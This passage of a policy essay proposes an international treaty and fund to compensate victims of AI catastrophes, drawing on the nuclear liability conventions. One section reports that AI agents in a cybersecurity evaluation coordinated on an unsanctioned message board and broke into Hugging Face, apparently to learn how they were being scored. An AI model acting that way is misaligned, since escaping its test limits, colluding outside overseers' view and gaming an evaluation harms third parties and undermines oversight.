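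The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives a sense of the lower end of possible losses. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital treatment. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

The seven members in the earlier example have a combined annual output of about $84 trillion. The table compares each loss with that output and with the $100 billion layer, with "several trillion" counted as $3 trillion.

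| Event | Loss | Share of the members' annual output | Covered by $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, large American companies only | $5.4 billion | 0.006% | All |
| AI catastrophe, direct damage | $100 billion | 0.12% | All |
| AI catastrophe, lost output | $3 trillion | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Lloyd's payments attack | $3.5 trillion | 4.2% | 2.9% |

The Lloyd's loss is spread over five years and includes countries outside the group, so the annual burden on the members would be less than 4.2%. Over the five years, the United States would lose the equivalent of 3.5% of one year's output, China 2.4% and Japan 4.5%.

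Whether the fund is large enough therefore depends more on which losses it covers than on any plausible increase in its size. States could cover $100 billion of direct damage, but they could not sensibly promise to make up for a worldwide recession through a liability treaty. They already have other tools for that, such as public spending and lower interest rates. An AI treaty would have to distinguish explicitly between direct damage and wider economic losses. For instance, it might cover money that vanished from corrupted accounts and the restoration of hospital records, but not the sales shops lost while card payments were down.

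Some harms are too large for any fund to cover, and others cannot be repaired with money. Courts can award money for a death, but this does little for the person who died. At $1 million per death, 100,000 deaths would use up a $100 billion fund. If someone used an AI system to start a pandemic that killed 7 million people, the recorded toll of Covid-19, the same rate would require $7 trillion. Money also cannot recall a published weapon design or buy medicine that nobody can make. And if an AI catastrophe destroyed the governments that had promised to pay, or killed most people, the treaty would be worthless. Those cases are a reason to spend money on prevention, and they should not determine the size of a compensation fund.

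### When every member is hit at once

The earlier calculation of what pooling achieves assumed that members' losses were unrelated. This is a reasonable approximation for reactors, since a burst pipe at a French plant does not cause one in Sweden, but a poor one for software, because a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause failures in every member state on the same day.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two members' losses move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall in step. Suppose n members have equal loss variance, every pair has the same correlation, and each member pays an equal share of the total. Then:

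each member's variance in the pool = its variance alone × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

Let V be the variance of one member's loss. The variance of the total loss is nV + n(n − 1)rV, where the first term is the sum of the members' variances and the second is the sum of the covariances, rV for each ordered pair of members. Each member pays 1/n of the total, so dividing this variance by n² gives the formula.

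The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is in dollars. The table gives the percentage by which pooling reduces it.

| Correlation | 13 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

If their losses were unrelated, the thirteen Brussels members would remove nearly three quarters of the uncertainty by pooling. At a correlation of 0.8, they would remove only a tenth, and recruiting 87 more members would barely help. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI catastrophes. It is probably low for an attack on one country's power grid and high for a fault in a model that businesses everywhere use.

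Whether a shared fund could be large enough also depends on who its members are. A pool of American allies that all rely on the same few American models would have highly correlated losses. Adding China, where many organisations use Chinese models, would spread the risk better than adding another dozen allies. Similarly, China largely escaped the CrowdStrike failure because few organisations there used the company's software. But a pool of allies would be easier to negotiate.

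### What sharing still does

Even when every member suffers a loss, some lose more than others. Pooling smooths out only these differences, so the part of the loss that hits all members equally remains. Rearranging the formula shows that the share of the variance that pooling removes is (1 − 1/n) × (1 − r).

The Lloyd's figures give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the United States, China and Japan contribute to a $100 billion fund in proportion to GDP, and the fund pays out in proportion to losses. In billions of dollars:

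| | Loss | Paid into the fund | Received by its victims | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,100 | 56 | 62 | +6 |
| China | 470 | 36 | 27 | −9 |
| Japan | 200 | 8 | 11 | +3 |

Only $9 billion of the $100 billion moves between countries. The other $91 billion goes from each country's taxpayers to victims in that country, and its government could have arranged that without a treaty.

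A treaty could achieve more with the same money by concentrating on the states that are hit hardest. Equalising the three countries' losses as a share of GDP would require China to transfer about $159 billion to the other two, or 9% of the combined loss of $1.77 trillion. A small member could benefit much more. If a country with an annual output of $50 billion lost a fifth of it, the seven members could replace the entire $10 billion with about 0.01% of their own annual output. A fund that paid out first where losses exceeded, say, 5% of GDP would help such countries most. This would differ from the nuclear treaties, which compensate individual victims regardless of how badly their country as a whole was hit.

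### A larger layer

The simplest remedy is for states to promise more money. The Brussels third tier of €300 million is about 0.0016% of its members' combined annual output of roughly $22 trillion. A $100 billion layer would be 0.12% of the seven AI members' output, about 75 times the Brussels share. A $1 trillion layer would be about 750 times the Brussels share.

States have made joint promises on this scale before, for risks they took seriously. The members of the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, have paid in about €80 billion and promised over €600 billion more if needed. But the mechanism makes loans, which governments are supposed to repay, whereas victims would keep their compensation. Finance ministries seem unlikely to promise $1 trillion that they would not get back, for a risk that nobody can measure. A layer of $100 billion seems closer to the upper limit.

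### Borrowing after the event

If all the members suffer losses at the same time, they cannot shift much of the cost to one another, but they can spread it over time. If they borrowed $1 trillion at 4% interest and repaid it over 30 years, they would owe about $58 billion a year, or 0.07% of their current output, instead of paying 1.2% immediately.

Japan has financed the Fukushima compensation in this way. The state gives a public body up to ¥15.4 trillion in bonds, which the body can exchange for cash as TEPCO needs money. The state recovers the money from annual charges on nuclear operators, extra charges on TEPCO, the future sale of the public body's TEPCO shares and some public funds. This has let TEPCO pay compensation for years without going bankrupt.

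Recovery has been slow, however. The Board of Audit calculates, according to 日本時事新聞, that the state will have its money back in fiscal 2050 if everything goes to plan. If TEPCO's extra payments and share price stay at their 2025 levels, recovery will take until 2065, 54 years after the accident. The plan assumes that the shares will sell for an average of ¥1,500 and raise ¥4 trillion. At the 2025 average price of ¥615, they would raise about ¥1 trillion. The extra payments also depend on TEPCO's profits, and the company paid nothing extra for 2022, when high fuel prices caused it to make a loss.

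Rising interest rates are another danger. Japan funds the scheme with one-year loans, which cost almost nothing while its interest rates were near zero. It paid ¥50.8 billion in interest in total from 2011 to 2025. At the average rate of March 2026, just under 1.3%, it would pay about ¥102 billion a year. Taxpayers cover this interest. An AI treaty should fix the interest rate for the long term where it can. It should also let financially stronger members borrow for the group, because lenders might refuse a small state, or charge it far more, just after a catastrophe.

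### A small reserve

Borrowing takes time to arrange, and the victims of a payments failure would need cash within days. The members could therefore collect part of the money in advance. If they paid in a total of $2 billion a year, or about 0.002% of their combined output, they would have $10 billion after five years. That is enough to give $1,000 each to 10 million people, or to keep many hospitals running while engineers restore their records.

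Dussart Desart's objection to a standing nuclear fund, that it would tie up capital for decades, is much weaker for a reserve of this size. The practical difficulty is making sure the reserve survives the catastrophe. Shares in technology companies would be a bad investment for it, because they would probably collapse just when the fund had to sell them. The members would do better to hold short-term government bonds and bank deposits in several currencies. They would also need a way to pay people that did not rely on the systems the catastrophe had disabled.

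## Whether states would join, and what would oblige them to pay

A joint tier for AI would need money from governments that distrust one another. Suppose again that the home state pays the first $50 billion of a $100 billion layer and the seven members share the rest in proportion to GDP. American taxpayers would then owe $18.5 billion after a Chinese company caused a catastrophe, and Chinese taxpayers would owe $11.6 billion after an American company caused one. Neither government seems likely to agree to that while they are competing to lead in AI.

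Rival governments would also have to give each other figures on chips and models that both guard closely. Without these, members could not settle their shares of the cost or judge one another's safety rules. Tran describes an international order shaped more by an AI arms race than by cooperation.

Governments also have alternatives that suit them better. Spending on prevention protects their own citizens, and deciding on aid after a catastrophe leaves them free to favour their friends or give nothing. In December 2026 the members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons agreed to help communities that nuclear tests had harmed, but put off creating an international trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). If governments that sympathise strongly with the victims hesitate over a common fund, rivals in AI may well refuse one.

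### How slowly the nuclear treaties took effect

The nuclear record supports part of this. Governments took far longer to bring their loss-sharing treaties into force than their main treaty on reactor safety:

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels Supplementary Convention | January 1963 | December 1974 | Almost 12 years |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | June 1994 | October 1996 | Just over 2 years |
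| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | September 1997 | April 2015 | 17½ years |
| Protocol amending the Brussels convention | February 2004 | January 2022 | Almost 18 years |

The UK Parliament's *Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention of 29 July 1960* gives the first date of entry into force, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Third International Workshop on the Indemnification of Damage* (2024) gives the dates for the 1997 convention and the 2004 protocol.

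The 1997 convention could not take effect until it had at least five members with a combined 400,000 megawatts of reactor capacity. By November 2000, thirteen states had signed it but only three had ratified it, according to the IAEA's status list. The United States ratified it in 2008, but the members' combined capacity was still too low until Japan joined in 2015.

Different problems delayed the 2004 protocol, which governments adopted alongside a protocol to the Paris Convention. The two took effect together. The Paris protocol changed rules on which courts hear claims, and European Union members cannot make treaties on that subject without the Union's permission. The Council of the European Union gave most of them permission within a month, but Slovenia, which joined the Union later that year, needed a separate decision in 2007. Operators also had to find cover for higher amounts and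 for injury claims up to thirty years old, which probably caused more of the delay. The members agreed to deposit their ratifications together in December 2021, according to the University of Oregon's treaty database, so those that were ready earlier had to wait for the others.

An AI treaty adopted in 2027 and ratified at the pace of the 1997 convention would take effect in about 2044. A minimum like the convention's 400,000 megawatts would lengthen the delay, because the United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power. If the treaty required members with 30% of the total, it could never take effect without American ratification. A lower minimum would let other states start without the United States, but their fund would be much smaller unless they agreed on a fixed total.

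### Who belongs and who stays out

Twenty-four states now belong to at least one of the two schemes:

| Scheme | Members |
|---|---|
| Brussels Supplementary Convention (13) | Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (12) | Argentina, Benin, Britain, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United States |

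Before Britain joined, the 1997 convention covered about 180 reactors, or 43% of those operating worldwide, according to the IAEA's *Fifth Meeting on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025). The members of the Paris Convention have another 92, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* (2026). The two joint schemes therefore cover roughly two thirds of the world's reactors.

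China, Russia and South Korea are the largest nuclear states outside both conventions. Ukraine signed the 1997 convention but has not ratified it. China sent observers to the June 2025 meeting of that convention's members, as did Germany, Brazil and fifteen other countries, so it is at least following the scheme.

The sceptics are right about rivals, which have not agreed to pay for each other's accidents. The United States does not share a nuclear fund with China or Russia, and India does not share one with Pakistan. But the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Space Liability Convention during the Cold War, and so each promised to pay for damage from its own space objects. This gives some reason to think that rivals would accept a home-state tier.

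Canada, India, Japan, the United States and thirteen European countries have all promised money in advance, so the sceptics would be wrong to claim that states never do. Most of these countries would probably have found it easier to promise nothing.

It is uncertain how far states can rely on the promise, because neither joint layer has ever paid out. Michael Shanks, the British energy minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that nobody had yet called on the 1997 fund. No accident in a Brussels member state has come close to needing the third tier. The two accidents that would have exhausted both schemes, Chernobyl and Fukushima, happened in countries outside them. The Soviet Union belonged to neither in 1986, and Japan did not join the 1997 convention until four years after Fukushima.

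Officials have only been able to practise applying the treaties in exercises. In 2001 they worked through a simulated accident at the Gravelines plant in France. In 2017 more than 170 people from 33 countries met in Bratislava to apply the treaties to an imaginary accident with damage across borders. The Brussels members are still working out how to apply their convention. In April 2026, 63 years after governments signed it, a working group presented them with a note on how to tell when the first and second tiers have run out. Officials working on AI could run similar exercises before they had a treaty, and these might quickly show which definitions do not work.

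### The clause written for the United States

American law did not fit the 1997 convention's ordinary rules because the Price-Anderson Act lets courts hold suppliers liable. This also kept the United States out of the Paris and Vienna conventions.

Article 2 of the annex solves this with what lawyers call a grandfather clause. It treats a country's law as good enough if, on 1 January 1995, that law already did three things and still does them:

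- It imposed strict liability for accidents with substantial damage outside the plant.
- It covered anyone else whom a court might hold liable.
- It made at least SDR 1 billion available for an accident at a civil power plant, and SDR 300 million for other civil installations.

The clause was written with the Price-Anderson Act in mind, though it names no country. The fixed date stops other states from passing a similar law later and claiming the same treatment. But if an American court hears claims over an accident abroad, the annex's ordinary rules override any conflicting American law. The United States was the first country to sign, on the day the treaty opened for signature, and *The Compensation Convention* credits the clause with removing a major obstacle to a worldwide scheme.

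An AI treaty could usefully borrow the clause's method of judging a national law by what it achieves for victims, whatever its legal theory. The treaty could accept both countries where victims can sue several companies and countries where they can sue only the developer, provided both offered strict liability and enough guaranteed money. A fixed date in the past would not help, because no country yet has an AI equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act.

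### What states got in return

States seem to have joined the 1997 convention mainly to help their nuclear industries trade. The UK government's *Energy Security Bill factsheet* (2023) explains that the United States, Canada and Japan are important partners for British nuclear projects, and that treaty relations with them remove barriers to investment. Britain deposited its instrument of accession on 3 October 2025, and the convention took effect there on 1 January 2026. Poland wants to join partly because an American consortium is to build its first nuclear plant. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed letting Poland and Lithuania join.

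Britain's contribution of about £6.6 million per accident therefore works almost like a membership fee for sharing one set of liability rules with eleven other countries. An AI treaty could similarly give a developer one court and one set of rules, when it might otherwise face lawsuits in thirty countries. A government with a large AI industry would value that. But Britain's share of the joint tier in the AI example is $2.4 billion, more than 200 times its nuclear contribution, and trade benefits may not justify a fee of that size. This is a reason to start with a joint tier much smaller than $100 billion and raise it once members have seen the treaty work.

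The EU has complicated membership of the nuclear liability conventions. Poland and Lithuania need EU authorisation to join because the convention's rules on courts overlap with EU law, and they must declare that EU rules on judgments will still apply among EU members. An AI treaty with a rule on courts would probably raise the same issue. Letting the EU itself join from the start would be simpler.

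### Paying into two funds

A state that belongs to both nuclear schemes might have to pay twice for one accident. Britain is the first to face this, and the IAEA reports that members of the 1997 convention discussed the overlap while Britain was preparing to join. The danger is smaller than it sounds, because each scheme covers only accidents for which an operator in one of its own member states is liable:

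| If a very large accident happens in | Britain pays into the Brussels third tier | Britain pays into the 1997 fund |
|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | No |
| The United States | No | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes |

At present Britain would have to pay into both funds only after an accident caused by a British operator, and the victims could then draw on both. If France also joined the 1997 convention, Britain and France would each owe both contributions after an accident caused by the other's operators. The Brussels members may use their third-tier money to meet their obligations under the 1997 convention only once all thirteen have joined it. The problem of double payment is therefore worst while several members have joined and several have not, which could discourage the next few from following Britain.

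The drafters expected the schemes to work together, and *The Compensation Convention* describes two ideas from the negotiations for how they would. Brussels money could help its members reach the SDR 300 million that the 1997 convention requires of them, or it could pay victims whom the worldwide fund had not fully compensated. The two 2004 protocols made the first idea pointless, because the minimum liability of operators in Brussels states is now well above SDR 300 million and the states' joint money is available only for damage above €1.2 billion.

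AI treaties could easily overlap in the same way if the G7 countries, for example, set up a fund and a wider group later set up another. Each treaty should specify which fund pays first and let members count payments to one fund towards what they owe the other.

### What counts as one incident

A member state's duty to pay depends on what counts as a "nuclear incident". The 1997 convention provides money for each incident, which it defines as an occurrence or "series of occurrences having the same origin" that causes nuclear damage. If one fault leads to three explosions at a plant over a week, they count as a single incident, so the convention provides only one fund for all three.

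With AI, the origin could be the training run that gave a model its flaw, the decision to release it, or the instruction that set it off. The choice could move enormous sums. Suppose a flaw in one model causes failures in five countries over a year, and the joint tier opens when an incident costs more than $20 billion:

| Loss in each country | Joint tier if this is one incident | Joint tier if these are five incidents |
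|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $55 billion | Nothing |
| $120 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |

In the smaller case, the total loss is $75 billion. If the failures count separately, none reaches the threshold, even though the developer runs out of money after the first $20 billion. In the larger case, the members would owe five full layers. Contributing governments would argue for whichever reading cost them less.

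A treaty could reduce this problem by making the joint tier available once the developer's money and insurance run out, however many incidents that takes. It could also cap what members owe for all the harm one model causes in a year. Insurers use similar yearly limits. Courts would still have to decide what counts as one model, since developers release many versions, but that is easier to settle than where a failure originated.

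The convention also covers the cost of reasonable preventive measures if an accident creates a "grave and imminent threat" of damage, even if no radiation escapes. The IAEA interprets the phrase as requiring a credible basis for expecting a release with severe consequences. The same rule would suit AI. If a dangerous model escaped its developer's control, hospitals and banks might have to disconnect their systems for days, and it would be perverse to compensate only those that waited until damage occurred.

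### Lists, courts, exclusions and deadlines

A list of reactors determines what each state contributes under the 1997 convention. Members must report a new reactor at least three months before nuclear material arrives. If another member objects successfully, the correction applies from the day that member raised the objection. Victims do not lose compensation if a government forgets to list a reactor.

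An AI treaty should keep that separation. Governments could list developers and large data centres, and perhaps require developers to give notice before very large training runs. But new models appear too quickly, and too many people alter them, for governments to use a list to decide who may claim. If an unlisted model causes the harm, victims should still receive compensation under the treaty, and the state that failed to list the model should be charged.

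It is harder to determine which court has jurisdiction. Under the 1997 convention, it is normally a court in the member state where the incident occurs. If courts in several countries qualify, their governments must agree on one. If the place of the incident can't be established with certainty, the courts of the installation state hear the claims. Most AI catastrophes would have no obvious location, so this last rule would usually apply, and all claims would go to the courts of the developer's home state.

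That has advantages, because the company, its records and most of its assets would be there. But the judges would decide how much their own government and its industry must pay, and thirty injured countries might not trust them. The choice of court also affects the size of the bill, because under the convention that court's law determines how far several kinds of economic and environmental loss are compensated. An AI treaty should define the covered losses itself, since a generous court could make foreign taxpayers cover losses that a strict one would reject.

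Other members may refuse to recognise a judgment that was obtained by fraud, followed an unfair hearing, or conflicts with their public policy or basic standards of justice. These exceptions rarely matter between friendly states, but a reluctant government in the United States or China could cite them as legal grounds for refusing to recognise a judgment from the other country.

The exclusion for armed conflict would also be difficult to apply to AI. When shells hit a reactor, the cause is clear. But if AI agents built on a stolen model shut down a power grid, investigators might suspect a foreign intelligence service for years without proving it, and contributors could withhold their money in the meantime. The treaty could presume that victims are covered unless a contributor proves that the damage was part of an armed conflict. Damage caused by criminals and terrorists should remain covered,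 as it is under nuclear law.

Deadlines for claims are the easiest part of the conventions to copy. Ten years would be ample for lost money and data, while thirty might make sense for injuries, for example if someone used AI to release a pathogen with long-term effects. Developers would have to keep their records for as long as people could file claims.

A state can leave the 1997 convention with a year's notice and remains bound only for incidents that happen before it leaves. Under the same rule, a state in an AI treaty could let its developer release a risky model, give notice, and leave before the model caused harm, since harm can come long after release. To prevent this, a state should stay responsible for every model that its developers released while it was a member.

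### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

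OpenAI could almost certainly pay for an intrusion like this, so a joint tier would have stayed closed. The event is still useful for checking the definitions:

| Question | Nuclear rule | Result for the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Is it one incident? | Occurrences with the same origin count together | Yes, if the evaluation is the origin |
| Is the system on a list? | Members list reactors before fuel arrives | Only if the list includes models under test |
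| Which court is competent? | The court where the incident occurs | Probably an American one |
| Does an exclusion apply? | War, civil war and insurrection | No |
| Is there time to claim? | At least three years from discovery | Yes |

The conclusion that there was one incident is less certain than it looks. Seven hundred agents took part, and a lawyer for the contributing states could argue that the incident originated in the agents' coordination rather than in the evaluation. Either origin gives a single incident here, but the choice between them would matter if some of the agents had gone on to attack an unrelated company a month later.

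A treaty that covered only commercial products would not have applied to the event, because the agents were taking a test, not serving customers. Nuclear law covers a reactor before it produces any electricity for sale, and an AI treaty should likewise cover models from the start of training.

The choice of court is fairly simple because OpenAI is an American company. But Hugging Face has users all over the world, and if the agents had altered a French hospital's model, the hospital would have had to bring its claim in the United States.

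Strict liability would have helped any victims. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Under nuclear-style rules, a victim would have to prove only that the agents caused the loss. The developer holds most of the evidence for that, so an AI treaty should give an independent investigator a right to the records after any serious incident, even without the developer's consent.

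### An international claims commission

A commission would avoid leaving all the claims to the home state's judges. Several governments proposed one for nuclear accidents in the 1990s, without success. Their reasons apply more strongly to AI, because a single catastrophe could produce claims in dozens of countries and languages.

Governments are now building such a body for Ukraine, an International Claims Commission that will decide claims for damage from Russia's invasion. More than 50 states and the European Union negotiated the convention on it. When Britain was considering the treaty, people had submitted nearly 90,000 claims to a register, and there could be up to ten million, according to a document published by the UK Parliament. By September 2026, forty countries had signed the convention, but only nine and the European Union had ratified it, short of the 25 ratifications needed,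 according to h.ua's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про Міжнародну компенсаційну комісію* (2026).

The claims commission for Ukraine can decide what Russia owes, but it has no way to make anyone pay. A House of Lords committee supported the convention creating the commission but warned of this problem, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords: Russia paying compensation to Ukrainians highly unlikely*. Under the supplementary nuclear conventions, states promise money, but no international body judges claims. An AI treaty could include both promised money and such a body.

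It would also need to simplify the claims process. A commission that decided 10,000 claims every working day would take about four years to decide 10 million. Paying fixed amounts for common losses, such as a frozen bank account, would be much faster than assessing each claim individually.

### Paying on a measured loss

The members could avoid most legal disputes in the first weeks by basing payments on a measurement. Caribbean governments have had an insurance pool that works this way since 2007. It pays a member soon after a hurricane based on data such as wind speed, without first inspecting each damaged house.

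For AI, the measure might be how long a country's payment system or hospitals are out of action. Suppose the treaty entitles a government to 0.25% of annual output for each day without electronic payments, starting on the second day. A country with an annual output of $50 billion that loses them for four days would receive $375 million. That would leave $225 million uncovered if its real loss were $600 million, but would exceed the loss by $175 million if it were only $200 million.

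Paying quickly means accepting such errors. A measured trigger would also release money after failures that had nothing to do with AI, like the CrowdStrike update. That seems acceptable for a small reserve of perhaps $10 billion, whose payments could be treated as advances and reclaimed if AI turned out not to be the cause. The same trigger would be a poor way to release the full $100 billion, because governments will want to know who caused a catastrophe before they pay that much.

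### If a government refuses to pay

The 1997 convention has no penalty for a member that refuses to pay its contribution. The other members must first consult it. If the dispute isn't settled within six months, any of them can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. If they choose arbitration and cannot agree on how to organise it, they must wait another six months before asking an outside official to appoint the arbitrators. A government could therefore delay the hearing for a year.

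A state can also opt out of these procedures when it joins. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero announced that Britain intended to opt out, as several other members had, to keep its "flexibility" in how it settles a particular dispute. A contributor that has opted out is still legally bound to pay, but no court or arbitrator can order payment under the convention.

This may be good enough when the bill is £6.6 million, since refusing to pay would harm Britain's reputation and nuclear trade more than the money saved would help it. A government that owed tens of billions of dollars to a rival's citizens would be under far more pressure at home to refuse. An AI treaty should not allow members to opt out of arbitration, even though that rule would keep some states from joining.

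Domestic preparation would do more than a better court to get members to pay. Before joining, each member could pass a law authorising the payment, so that its legislature would not have to vote on it during a crisis. Members could also deposit signed promissory notes with the body that runs the fund, as donors to the World Bank's fund for poor countries do. A government could still refuse to honour its note, but lenders would notice that it had defaulted on a debt.

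Governments do not appear to have begun talks in 2026 on sharing the cost of an AI catastrophe. The United Nations' proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for skills and computing power, and this year's compensation negotiations have been about nuclear reactors and Ukraine.
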